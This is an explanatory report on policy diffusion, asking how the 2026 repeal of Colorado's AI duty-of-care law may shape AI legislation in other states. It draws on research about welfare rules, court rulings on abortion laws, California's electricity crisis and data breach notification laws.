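# How the visible failure of one jurisdiction's AI law affects AI laws elsewhere

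## How laws spread between governments, and what counts as a failed law

In 2024 Colorado passed what many people called the first comprehensive artificial intelligence (AI) law in the United States. This duty-of-care law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly over a job, a home or medical care because of traits such as race or sex. The law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before its start date, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that repealed and replaced it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) called the new law lighter-touch. It is closer to a disclosure law, which mainly requires notices, explanations or published documents. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, conceded that he had been "a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News'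 *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

After one jurisdiction's AI law visibly fails, other legislatures could drop the idea, pass something narrower or go ahead with much the same design.

Political scientists study such reactions as policy diffusion, in which one government's policy choice changes the odds that another government makes the same choice. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke 2026), which covers 25 years of research on US states, includes the point that the odds can go down as well as up. A failed law that scares off other governments is therefore a case of diffusion, as is a popular law that other governments copy. Other states' actions after May 2026 are on record, but it is much harder to establish whether they acted because of Colorado.

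### Four mechanisms

Governments influence one another in several ways. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tested four of them against each other.

Learning means adopting or avoiding a policy because of its results elsewhere, like a child who avoids the stove after seeing someone touch a hot burner. Imitation means copying a policy because of who adopted it, without regard to its results, like a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Competition means choosing a policy to avoid losing business, residents or revenue to another jurisdiction. For example, a town might delay a restaurant smoking ban because diners could drive to the next town. Coercion means changing policy under pressure from a higher or stronger government, as when US states raised their drinking ages to avoid losing federal highway money.

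Some scholars do not count coercion as a way that laws spread. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, argue that a government under orders is not really reacting to a choice made elsewhere. But coercion is hard to leave out of an account of AI law, because the Trump administration has pushed for preemption, meaning a federal law or rule that displaces state law.

Shipan and Volden studied the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and three kinds of antismoking law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits in restaurants, and rules to keep tobacco from minors. They found evidence for all four mechanisms. A city's odds of adopting a law rose by 49 percent when the same kind of law in other cities covered ten percentage points more of the state's population, which they interpreted as learning. A city was three times as likely to adopt a law if its nearest bigger neighbour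 already had it, which they took as a sign of imitation. As evidence of competition, they found that having three neighbours without the law within ten miles, each the size of the city itself, cut a city's odds of adoption by 14 percent compared with having no near neighbours. Where state law overrode local rules, which they treated as coercion, the odds fell by 94 percent.

Those figures come from testing one mechanism at a time. When Shipan and Volden put all four into a single model, the coefficient for the bigger neighbour fell by more than half, mainly because much of the apparent imitation was learning from cities in general. Imitation also faded fastest, with its estimated effect dropping by nearly a further half after two years, while learning and competition lost less than a quarter. Coercion held up in every version of the model, though it can provoke the local rules it aims to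 stop. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before a state law blocked new ones, and they passed 89 in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

The study's measure of success is poorly suited to failed laws. Shipan and Volden had no data on how well each city's smoking law worked, so they counted how many people already lived under one and treated wide adoption as a sign of success. They justified this by noting that cities rarely repealed these laws and that health research had found them effective. Neither reason applies to Colorado's Act, which the state repealed before it took effect.

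Competition, by contrast, carries over easily. When one state repeals its law, any state that keeps a similar one has one more rival without it. That makes going ahead less attractive, even if nobody has learned anything about the law itself.

### Five kinds of failure

A visible failure is a widely reported veto, delay, repeal, court defeat or poor result of a law or bill. These are very different events, and what an observer can learn from one depends on what went wrong. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, lists three things policymakers can learn about a policy elsewhere: whether it achieved its goals, what difficulties came up in implementing it, and how much political support it had.

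Political support alone can be enough to move other governments. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, 65.4 percent of voters backed a ban on burqas, which hardly anyone there wears apart from rich tourists. Gilardi and Wasserfallen describe how politicians in other cantons quickly proposed the same ban, having learned that the idea won votes. Similarly, a law that fails politically can discourage other governments from copying it.

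**A bill that never passes** is probably the least informative kind of failure. Most bills die, and the cause may be a crowded calendar or a dispute between two chambers rather than a flaw in the bill. A legislator in another state can still find out who lobbied against the bill and which clause split its supporters.

Observers learn more from a veto, because governors usually publish their reasons and a legislative majority has already voted for the text. After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, lawmakers elsewhere could read his objections and write bills that avoided them, though those objections were one official's predictions about an untested law.

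**A repeal or delay before the law takes effect** happens after companies and agencies have started to prepare. Their complaints are more concrete than those in a hearing on a new bill. They may cite a definition that nobody can apply, or guidance that has not arrived. Observers learn about drafting, implementation and the strength of the opposition. The cost figures at this point are estimates, and the firms that supply them often want the law repealed.

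**A court defeat** provides legal information, and how widely that information applies depends on the grounds for the ruling. If a federal judge finds that a law violates the First Amendment, laws with the same design are at risk in every state, even though a trial court's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere. But a ruling about a defect in one state's procedure does not threaten other states' laws. The stage of the case also matters. Many defeats are injunctions, which are court orders that stop a law from being enforced. A preliminary injunction lasts only while the case runs, and the judge who issues it has usually predicted who will win but not yet decided the case.

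**Poor results in operation** are the only kind of failure that provides outcome evidence, meaning information about what a law did once in force. This evidence takes months or years to gather, and people will dispute it. For example, when a privacy statute leads to many lawsuits, the companies that have to pay see the law as failing, while the people suing see it as being enforced.

A law can fail in more than one way. A federal court blocked enforcement of Colorado's Act with a temporary restraining order on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the repeal followed seventeen days later. A legislator in another state could have drawn a lesson about constitutional litigation, lobbying or drafting, but not about whether the Act reduced discrimination.

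### What other governments do next

Other jurisdictions can respond to a law's failure in three ways. They can drop the idea (deterrence), legislate on the same problem with a different design (reshaping), or adopt much the same design anyway (persistence). Each response should leave traces in public records.

| Response | Bill counts | Dates | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Bills on the whole problem fall below their earlier trend | Sponsors withdraw pending bills, and few new ones appear in the next session | Little new text to compare |
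| Reshaping | Bills on the problem hold steady or rise, while bills of the old design fall | Amendments and new versions follow the failure | Definitions and scope survive; the contested duty shrinks or disappears |
| Persistence | Bills of the old design hold steady or rise | Legislatures keep passing them after the failure | The contested duty stays, sometimes nearly word for word |

Counts of AI laws need to be compared with a baseline. States had enacted one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, according to *Regulating AI* (2026). With growth that fast, deterrence could slow the increase without ever causing a decline. A total for all AI bills is also nearly useless, because laws on deepfakes or chatbots can multiply while duty-of-care laws disappear, so researchers have to sort bills by their design before counting them.

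Dates can also be misleading. Most state legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer, so a repeal in mid-May comes too late to affect many bills that year. Most of the reaction to Colorado's repeal should come in 2027.

### How researchers look for influence

The standard tool is event history analysis, which estimates what raises or lowers the chance that a government adopts a policy in a given year. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought it into the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries, and Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, explain how it works. The researcher builds a table with one row for each state in each year, beginning when the first state adopts; for lotteries that was New Hampshire in 1964. A state's row holds a 0 until the year it adopts, when it holds a 1, and after that the state leaves the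 table. The states still in it are the "risk set", the ones that could yet adopt. In its simplest form the model is then

log( h / (1 − h) ) = a + b × N + c × X

where h is the chance that a state adopts this year, given that it has not done so yet. N measures what other governments have done, such as the share of neighbouring states with a lottery. X stands for the state's own traits, such as income or party control, and a sets the baseline. If N goes up by an amount d, the odds of adoption multiply by e raised to the power b × d. Shipan and Volden's learning result comes straight out of this. Their coefficient b was 3.98, and ten percentage points is 0.10, so the odds multiply by e^0.398, or about 1.49.

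A researcher could test for deterrence by adding a variable that switches from 0 to 1 once a prominent law has failed elsewhere, and checking whether its coefficient is negative. But Colorado's repeal reached every other state at the same moment, along with everything else that happened in 2026, so this variable alone could not isolate the repeal's effect. The researcher would need to compare states with different exposure, for example by checking whether adoption drops more in states that border Colorado or have the same party in power. Party may be the better measure of exposure. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) examined 602 state policies since the 1950s and found that the best predictor of adoption was adoption by nearby states until 2000, and by politically aligned states since then. They present this as a descriptive finding, not as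 proof of cause.

Event history analysis is poorly suited to studying failed laws for two other reasons. First, a state drops out of the data once it adopts a law, so any later repeal is missing. The main database that DellaVigna and Kim used also does not record repeals, because they are rare. Second, researchers tend to choose policies that many states adopted, which biases the evidence towards success.

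The second is the small number of adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa re-ran the same model on each of 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted, adding a year of adoptions at a time. Estimates of how much neighbouring states influenced adoption swung widely until about 20 states had adopted. That effect reached statistical significance at some stage for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those its significance came and went. Mallinson and Jansa say AI policy deserves study from the start, but warn against drawing general conclusions while a policy is still spreading. Far fewer than 20 states have adopted duty-of-care laws for AI, so the evidence on them has to come from close comparison of cases.

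In a paired-state design, each observation is a pair of states in a given year, and the outcome is 1 when state B moves its policy towards state A's. Researchers can then test whether B moves towards some states more than others, such as those with better results or a similar ideology. To study the effect of a failure, they can test whether B stops moving towards A once A's law is in trouble.

Text reuse, or shared wording between bills, measures borrowing more directly. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, including bills that never became law. It used a procedure that biologists had developed to match genetic sequences. The procedure adds points for words that match in the same order, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and picks out the best-scoring stretch. For instance, it could line up bills in Alaska and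 North Carolina that both proposed a "compact for a balanced budget", even though one said "article 6" and the other "article 80". Both bills also contain the phrase "is amended by adding", which appears in many bills on any subject, so researchers have to discount such boilerplate. The result is a degree of similarity rather than a yes-or-no answer, which helps distinguish reshaping from persistence.

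### Why parallel action is not proof

Matthews and Boehmke write that diffusion "demands more than parallel action". Two legislatures that face the same problem may reach the same answer without looking at each other. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Volden, Ting and Carpenter modelled governments that learn only from their own experience and governments that also learn from one another's. They found that the two looked alike in many respects, and concluded that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

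Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, placed 49 simulated states on a seven-by-seven grid, gave each the worse of two policies, and let them choose again over ten rounds. In one version, states judged the policies by their own results, and in the other mostly by their neighbours' results. Clusters of states with similar policies were an unreliable sign of influence. A better sign was states switching policy and then switching back while their politics stayed stable, which the simulation linked to learning from others. The model covers only learning from how well policies work, so it is of little use for understanding laws that fail before anyone can observe a result.

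Changes to other states' AI laws after Colorado's repeal may come from pressures the states share, rather than from the repeal itself. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), linked the repeal to growing worry about overregulation, and cited the federal push for preemption and the European Union's agreement to delay its own AI Act. Lawmakers in every other state could see both events. A state that shelves its bill in 2027 may be responding to one of them, and would have shelved it even if Colorado had kept its law.

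Shared wording can also come from a common template, so two states with similar bills may never have read each other's. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows matching passages in West Virginia's and Utah's guidance for schools and in a template from TeachAI, but its counts of shared phrases do not establish who copied whom. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, has used text comparison to trace language in AI bills back to model bills, including one from the software company Workday and another from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

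Stronger evidence of Colorado's influence would be a sponsor who mentions Colorado when cutting a clause, or a bill that keeps Colorado's distinctive definitions but omits the specific duty that caused problems there.

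## What research shows about learning from failed policies

Colorado's repeal is too recent to show much about how other legislatures react, but researchers have long studied failures in other fields, including welfare, unemployment insurance, abortion and electricity. Many of those policies, unlike Colorado's Act, ran for years before they failed, so other governments could examine their results.

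### Welfare rules that failed in another state

In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash welfare programme with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gave states wide freedom to write their own rules for moving recipients into work. States tried many rules in the first few years and dropped some. Craig Volden, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, used this period to test whether states abandon a policy that has failed elsewhere.

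*Failures* (Volden 2016) compares pairs of states that had the same welfare rule, covering all 50 states from 1997 to 2002. It counts a state's policy as failing if the state did poorly at moving welfare recipients into jobs, reducing the number of people on welfare, or reducing poverty. When one state's policy failed, the other state became much more likely to abandon its own.

States learned from each other's failed policies mainly when their politics were similar. According to *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures*, a summary from the UVA Batten School at Volden's own university, a state was far less likely to learn from another when the two were more than 70 points apart on an ideology scale. Conservative states, for example, did not drop policies at a significant rate after those policies failed in liberal states.

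Volden also claims in his article that learning from failure is more common in states with professional legislatures, which pay members almost $100,000 a year, than in states with citizen legislatures, which pay less than $10,000. Members of citizen legislatures usually have other jobs and few staff, so they have less time to follow what happens in other states. Volden told his university that states learn from failure "only if they have highly professional state legislatures", which is a stronger claim than the one in his article.

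Welfare figures are only a rough guide to whether a rule worked, because a state's welfare rolls can also shrink when employers are hiring and grow in a recession like the one that began in 2001. Legislators who dropped a rule because of bad figures in other states may have learned the wrong lesson. Two states could also have dropped the same rule because the same downturn hit both. The ideological pattern is some evidence against that explanation, though states with similar politics are often neighbours and may share downturns.

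Volden's finding applies only partly to Colorado, because he studied states that already had a policy and could see how it had performed elsewhere. Most legislators who look at Colorado are still deciding whether to pass such a law.

### Who learns from what

Governments look for different things in another government's experience. *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (Gilardi 2010) separates a reform's policy results from its electoral results. It studies cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich democracies, measured by the replacement rate, the share of a worker's pay that unemployment insurance covers. These cuts were politically risky, since in a 1996 survey of 13 countries, an average of only 22.5 percent of people wanted their government to spend less on unemployment benefits.

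Gilardi also worked with pairs of countries, A and B. For each pair, he gave a year the value 1 if A cut its replacement rate and B had already made a cut during its last completed electoral term. He recorded how unemployment in B had changed over that term, how many votes B's governing party had won or lost, and which parties held the cabinet posts in A. He kept only the 3,332 cases in which B had made a cut, because otherwise A had nothing to copy.

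Averaged across all governments, neither unemployment nor election results in B had a clear effect on A. Effects appeared once Gilardi took account of party:

| Cabinet in country A | What happened in country B | Change in the chance that A followed |
|---|---|---|
| All posts held by the left | Unemployment fell instead of rising | Up about 7 percentage points |
| All posts held by the right | The governing party gained votes instead of losing them | Up about 4 percentage points |

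Right-wing governments were willing to cut benefits whether or not unemployment had fallen elsewhere. Left-wing governments were about 14 percentage points less likely than right-wing ones to follow a country where unemployment had risen. When a governing party abroad had lost badly after cutting benefits, left-wing and right-wing governments no longer differed in how likely they were to follow.

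In only 18.7 percent of cases, B's unemployment had fallen and its governing party had also gained votes, so most governments had to decide which result mattered more to them. The finding about elections is also more robust. When Gilardi counted only cuts of more than 0.75 points, left and right no longer differed significantly in their response to unemployment, but they still did in their response to election results.

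Gilardi's explanation does not require anyone to be irrational. People start with beliefs about a policy and revise them when new evidence arrives, and the more confident they are, the less they move. In a simple version,

revised belief = (w × prior belief + v × evidence) / (w + v)

where w is the person's confidence in the prior belief and v is the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beliefs run from −4 (the policy does harm) to +4 (it works well), and that a failure elsewhere counts as evidence of −4 with strength 1. A confident supporter who starts at +4 with a confidence of 3 moves to +2 and still supports the policy. An undecided legislator who starts at 0 with a confidence of 1 moves to −2 and turns against it. An opponent who starts at −4 stays there. All three have seen the same failure, and only the undecided legislator has changed sides.

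Gilardi could not measure these prior beliefs. He assumed they varied with party, so he could not distinguish a government that doubts a policy works from one that dislikes it for other reasons.

Experiments can better isolate the role of party and ideology because researchers control what each official reads. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden, Dynes and Shor, 2017) reports two experiments in national surveys of US city officials. The officials read short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and could ask to learn more. Officials whose ideology set them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. They were less reluctant when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded or that officials from their own party had adopted it. Even officials whose ideology favored a policy were less interested when the other party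 had adopted it.

These experiments measured curiosity, which requires little of an official, and they tested news of success rather than failure. If officials treat bad news the same way, they will pay most attention to failures in places that their own party runs. Colorado's repeal would then matter more to Democrats, because a Democratic governor signed both the Act and its replacement, and Democratic legislators elsewhere cannot easily dismiss it as the other party's mistake. Many Republicans already opposed laws of this kind and had little to learn from it.

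### Court rulings and borrowed text

Court rulings show more clearly than welfare statistics whether a law has failed, and courts publish their reasons. In *Into the Words*, Hinkle (2015) studied how federal appellate rulings affected whether other states adopted a type of law and how much wording they took from a state that already had it. She collected the state laws passed from 1973 to 2010 on six types of abortion regulation and used WCopyFind, a plagiarism-detection program, to calculate how much of a new law's phrasing came from an older one.

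*How states learn from the success or failure of other states' laws* (Hinkle, 2016) found that when a court ruled a law unconstitutional, the probability that another state adopted the same type of law fell by up to 28 percent. The absolute change was small because few states adopted such a law in any given year. The yearly probability was 0.015 when no court had ruled, and a 28 percent cut would take that to about 0.011. When the Supreme Court upheld a law, the probability rose to 0.019.

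Court rulings had a larger effect on the wording of laws. Normally, about 3 percent of a new law's text came from an earlier law in another state. That share rose to 7 percent when the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier law, and to 21.1 percent when the appeals court for the new state's region had upheld it. An appeals court's decisions bind every state in its region, so legislators there could copy the approved text with little legal risk.

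This is good evidence for reshaping. Legislators who still want a law after a similar one loses in court elsewhere have a strong reason to find a version that survived in court and copy its wording. Hinkle's data more directly support the claim that legislators copy approved text than the claim that they avoid rejected text, which she presents mainly as common sense.

Evidence from abortion law may understate how much a court defeat deters similar laws elsewhere. Some advocacy groups promote laws because they want a lawsuit that could change constitutional doctrine, and a defeat will not deter them. Legislators who want a law that survives will probably be more cautious. However, Hinkle studied appellate rulings, and many of the court defeats for newer technology laws are only preliminary injunctions from trial courts, which may deter less.

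### Conditions for learning

Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can learn from it. In *Mea Culpa?*, James (2021) used failed juvenile justice policies in Texas and Washington to study when officials admit failure. She concluded that the state must have agencies able to gather data about a policy, which she distinguished from being able to analyse data. Even good analysts can't identify a failure if nobody has kept the records. The two cases show how states can miss their own failures, but not how often they do.

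Missing data also affects which failures other governments hear about. A veto, repeal or court defeat makes the news the day it happens, but without data on its effects, a law that stays in force for ten years and achieves nothing may never be recognized as a failure. Legislators therefore probably hear much more about laws that failed politically or legally than about laws that did not work. As a result, other governments can treat a repealed AI law as a warning and still use an ineffective AI disclosure law as a model.

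Shipan and Volden's *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021) argues that good policies spread and bad ones do not when other states can observe policy experiments, have time to learn from them, and have policymakers with the incentives and expertise to do so. Shipan and Volden count a policy as good if its benefits outweigh its costs, it achieves its goals, or it follows best practice.

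They use the COVID-19 pandemic to show why time matters. California was the first state to order its residents to stay at home, in March 2020, and by April 2 thirty-eight states had followed. Experts thought the orders would work, but nobody had evidence on how well, how to design them or how much they would damage the economy. Governors copied one another because they could not wait for that evidence.

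Mask mandates spread more slowly. Only a few states had them in April, and Ohio quickly reversed its own after a public backlash. Governors could then compare states. By one estimate, mandates in 15 states prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases. By August most states had a mandate, including some whose leaders had earlier opposed one. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that other things changed as well. The virus was surging again in early summer, and prominent Republicans had begun to endorse masks, which lowered the political risk for Republican governors.

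The conditions for learning are demanding, and the book describes eighteen obstacles. In an interview for UVA Batten School's *Why Do Bad Policies So Often Spread But Good Ones Don't?*, Volden said that people often fight over state policies on partisan grounds before anyone has seen how well they work. This happened with Colorado's Act.

A government may also fail to adopt a policy for reasons unrelated to a bad example. Henderson's *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning* describes three ways a government can end up not adopting a policy. Something may prevent officials from learning about it. They may learn about it but be unable to act on the lesson, perhaps because they lack money or votes. Or they may learn that the policy turned out badly and reject it, as when other Australian states watched one state's mandatory smart electricity meter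 programme go wrong and decided against their own.

Henderson counts a case only if there is substantial evidence, such as government policy documents, that officials seriously considered the policy. The same rule makes sense for AI laws, since a state where nobody ever introduced a duty-of-care bill cannot count as one that Colorado's repeal deterred.

### Learning or independent experiments

Most of this research uses the order in which governments act as evidence of learning. The formal model by Volden, Ting and Carpenter shows how that evidence can be misleading.

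In their model, each government chooses between an existing policy and a new one. Governments know how well the existing policy works and where both policies stand ideologically, but they don't know how well the new policy works until one of them tries it. Each government cares about both effectiveness and ideology, and after the first period it can keep the new policy or go back.

Even if governments learned only from their own experience, they could appear to be learning from one another's failures. Those with extreme views would pick the policy that suits their ideology, whatever its results. Gilardi gives the examples of conservatives who would reject strict gun control even if it clearly saved lives and liberals who would reject the death penalty even if it reduced crime. Moderate governments would try the new policy and drop it if it disappointed them. An outside observer would see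 several similar states adopt a policy at about the same time and then abandon it one after another, without any of them having looked at the others.

Volden's welfare study is open to the objection that two moderate states might adopt the same work rule, get the same poor results and drop it separately. The most persuasive cases of learning would be states that dropped a rule because it had failed elsewhere, while their own results were still good.

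When governments can learn from one another, the model instead predicts that fewer will experiment, because trying a new policy is risky and each has a reason to let others go first. This gives states a motive to hold back on AI laws even when no law has failed. A state that was waiting for Colorado to test the duty of care still doesn't know whether it works, and will have to wait for another state to try it.

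When a state without a duty-of-care law decides not to pass one, its own experience cannot explain the decision, because it has no results from such a law. The state may have learned from another state's failure, but the rival explanation is a shared pressure, such as the federal push for preemption.

### California's electricity crisis

The strongest historical example of deterrence comes from electricity. Until the 1990s, most Americans bought power from a regulated monopoly that owned the power plants and the lines. Congress opened the wholesale market to competition in 1992, and states then began to let customers choose their supplier, a reform known as restructuring or deregulation. California was among the first states to pass such a law, in 1996.

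*Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001), a Congressional Budget Office paper, reports that California's law required the three big private utilities to sell half of their fossil-fuel plants, and they eventually sold all of them. The law discouraged them from signing long-term supply contracts, so they had to buy nearly half of their power on a market for immediate delivery. It also froze the prices they could charge customers until 2002 or until they had recovered certain old costs. Legislators expected wholesale prices to fall because the western states had about 20 percent more generating capacity than they needed.

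By the summer of 2000 that surplus was gone because the economy had grown, the weather was hot, and dams were producing less power. Wholesale prices rose above the frozen retail price, and two of the utilities lost money on every unit of power they bought on the market. San Diego's utility had already recovered its old costs and could pass wholesale prices on, so its customers paid three times as much as the summer before. Rolling blackouts began in January 2001, and Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the three utilities, declared bankruptcy that April.

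Other states reacted within weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *Other States Put Brakes on Deregulation* reported in February 2001 that 24 states and the District of Columbia had approved restructuring, 18 states were considering it, and eight had stayed out. Of the 24, Nevada, Arkansas, New Mexico, Montana, West Virginia and Oklahoma had delayed their plans or seemed likely to. Among the 18, Minnesota and North Carolina had stalled. Support for a federal deregulation law had also collapsed.

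By 2010, electricity restructuring was active in 15 states and the District of Columbia, and seven states, including California, had suspended it, according to the US Energy Information Administration. All 15 active states had approved their plans before the crisis. None of the 18 states still considering restructuring in early 2001 had joined them.

Officials' statements at the time are unusually direct evidence that California caused part of this. Nevada's governor, who postponed his state's plan, told legislators that "we must learn from the mistakes of California". The sponsor of New Mexico's law asked for a delay until at least 2007 so that residents would not face the risks that Californians did. David Hoyle, a North Carolina state senator who was helping to draft his state's plan, said it would be impossible to pass anything until people understood what had gone wrong. Arkansas chose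 to delay until October 2003 at the earliest, and a spokesman for its governor said the state wanted to see what happened elsewhere.

Still, the counts probably overstate California's effect. Restructuring had spread fastest where power was expensive, especially in the Northeast. Many states that had not yet acted had cheap power and less to gain, and some would probably have declined anyway. Oklahoma, for example, had some of the lowest rates in the country, and its attorney general worried about losing them. Nevada had already postponed its plan once. Western states also faced some of the same supply shortages as California, so officials had reason to worry about their own supplies as well as California's example.

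Many experts thought other states were drawing the wrong lesson. Farmer and his co-authors blamed California's plan, not its objective, and wrote that deregulation "was never achieved". A frozen retail price gave customers no reason to use less power when it was scarce and left the utilities to absorb the losses. They pointed to San Diego, where people cut their use while they were paying market prices. A similar small drop statewide would have prevented some of the disruption. Early in 2001, *A Short Honeymoon for Utility Deregulation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, had also named retail price caps as one of the causes.

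This argument is plausible, but supporters of almost any failed reform can say that nobody carried it out properly. Sceptics also had evidence from Los Angeles and Sacramento, where city-owned utilities stayed outside the plan and there were fewer problems than in the rest of the state. Farmer and his co-authors replied that continued regulation of those utilities worsened the shortage in the rest of California by limiting how much power they could sell there.

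Most officials who stopped their plans did so before the argument ended. The Congressional Budget Office published its analysis seven months after the Los Angeles Times counted the delays. Virginia's legislators did distinguish their design from California's. They had planned a long transition, and companies in the state had been building power plants for ten years. A state House panel voted down a delay in February 2001, and Virginia kept its plan until 2007, when it ended retail choice of electricity supplier for most customers.

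The repeal of Colorado's AI Act should deter legislators elsewhere less than California's electricity crisis did. Californians lost power and paid higher bills, and legislators everywhere could imagine the same happening to their own voters, whereas Colorado's repeal harmed nobody so visibly. The electricity case also shows that when a failure has frightened people, a good argument about a policy's design may not save the idea behind it.

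### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows why different failures can lead to deterrence, reshaping or persistence. The numbers are invented for illustration, and no study has estimated them. Suppose a legislator backs a bill if

qB − C − rL > 0

where q is the chance that the law works, B is the benefit if it does, and C is the cost of passing it. The chance that a later legislature repeals the law or a court strikes it down is r, and L is the political loss to the legislator if that happens. The table compares a broad bill, such as a duty-of-care law, with a narrow one, such as a disclosure law.

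| Bill and situation | q | B | C | r | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad bill, low risk of repeal | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Broad bill, high risk of repeal | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | −0.6 |
| Narrow bill | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Broad bill, high risk, voters reward trying | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Broad bill, low risk, poor results elsewhere | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 6 | −0.2 |

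At first the legislator prefers the broad bill, which scores 1.8 to the narrow bill's 1.4. After a prominent repeal elsewhere, the legislator sees a greater risk of the same thing happening at home, so r rises. Once r passes about 0.27, the narrow bill scores higher. The broad bill's score does not fall below zero until r passes 0.5, so a legislator with no narrow option drops the idea only after a much larger rise in r.

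Repealing a law before it takes effect changes r but not q, because the law has had no chance to work or fail. California's blackouts lowered q for anyone who blamed restructuring itself, and raised L because governors did not want to be blamed for blackouts. A court ruling mostly affects r, and it can lower r for a bill that avoids the clause the judge rejected.

The political loss L varies a good deal between legislators. If voters reward a legislator for trying, L might be only 1, and the broad bill then scores 2.4 even when the risk of repeal is high. This is one way such bills can persist. Some evidence supports including L. In *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation*, Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann found that electoral incentives affected decisions to try new policies around the time of US welfare reform.

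The formula favors risky bills by counting the full expected benefit qB even if the law is repealed. If a repealed law brings no benefit, the score becomes (1 − r)qB − C − rL. The broad bill then scores 0.8 at the low risk of repeal, less than the narrow bill's 1.1. At the high risk, it scores −0.6 even when voters reward trying, so a legislator who cares mainly about what the law achieves would give it up.

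## Data breach notification laws: spread without a visible failure

California passed the first US law that made organisations tell people when someone had obtained their personal data without permission. The law was never repealed or struck down, and by 2018 every other state had passed one of its own. The case is a baseline for comparison with laws that failed, because it shows how fast a technology law can spread when the original survives, and how much other states change it even then.

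### What California's law required

California's governor approved Senate Bill 1386 on September 25, 2002, and it took effect on July 1, 2003. The legislature was worried about identity theft, in which criminals use someone's personal details to open accounts or borrow money. The legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) cites 1,932 cases that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department received in 2000, more than double the year before.

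Under the law, a state agency or a company doing business in California had to notify any California resident if it believed an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal information. Personal information meant a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state ID number, or a bank or card number with any code needed to use it. The law set no fixed deadline but required notice "without unreasonable delay". Injured customers could sue for damages (a private right of action). Organisations did not have to report breaches to the attorney general, but they had to notify residents even if a breach seemed unlikely to hurt anyone.

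The duty to notify depended on where the affected person lived. According to FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy*, the law applied even if a company kept its records outside California.

The bill passed almost unanimously, despite some industry opposition. The Investment Company Institute, the trade group for investment funds, argued in its letter *California Senate Bill 1386, June 2002* (2002) that the bill would neither reduce nor prevent identity theft and would cost Californians millions. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind the law, later described the legislative process as "far more random, dramatic, and idiosyncratic than any flow chart could ever describe". He also said he had wanted a bill that was likely to pass.

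### ChoicePoint and the rush of 2005

For two years after the law took effect, no other state had a breach notification law. Legislators elsewhere probably had little reason to pay attention to it, since the notices it required went only to Californians.

That changed in February 2005. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that bought and sold personal information, had given criminals posing as legitimate businesses data on about 145,000 people, a count that later rose to 163,000. It had learned of the breach in October 2004, Bank Systems & Technology reported, but at first it told only the 35,000 affected Californians. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) says the company agreed to notify everyone else only after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it to. ChoicePoint then used California's law to guide the nationwide mailing, according to Claims Journal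 (2007).

The ChoicePoint breach made the effect of California's law clear. The company had lost the same kind of data about people in many states, but it wrote only to those whose state required it. Within days, Georgia legislators proposed a bill modelled on California's. Twenty-six states considered notification bills that year, and 22 enacted them, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015).

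Many of those laws did not take effect until 2006. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, recorded when each law took effect. The last column below shows each year's new adopters divided by the number of states that still had no law when the year began. This is the simplest version of the chance of adoption used in event history analysis.

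| Year | Laws taking effect | Total | Share of remaining states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 2004 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 | 16% |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 | 46% |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 | 36% |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 | 43% |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 | 38% |

The number of new laws fell sharply after 2006 because fewer states were left to pass one. The chance that a state without a law would pass one stayed at around 40 percent. Someone counting only new laws could have mistaken the fall for a loss of interest, and the same mistake is possible with any law that many states have already passed.

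The last five states were much slower. Mississippi passed its law in 2010, Kentucky in 2014 and New Mexico in 2017. South Dakota's governor signed the forty-ninth on March 21, 2018, and Alabama's signed the fiftieth a week later, according to the National Law Review's *Data Breach Notification Laws Now Enacted in All 50 States* (2018). By then a breach at the credit bureau Equifax had exposed the data of nearly 148 million Americans.

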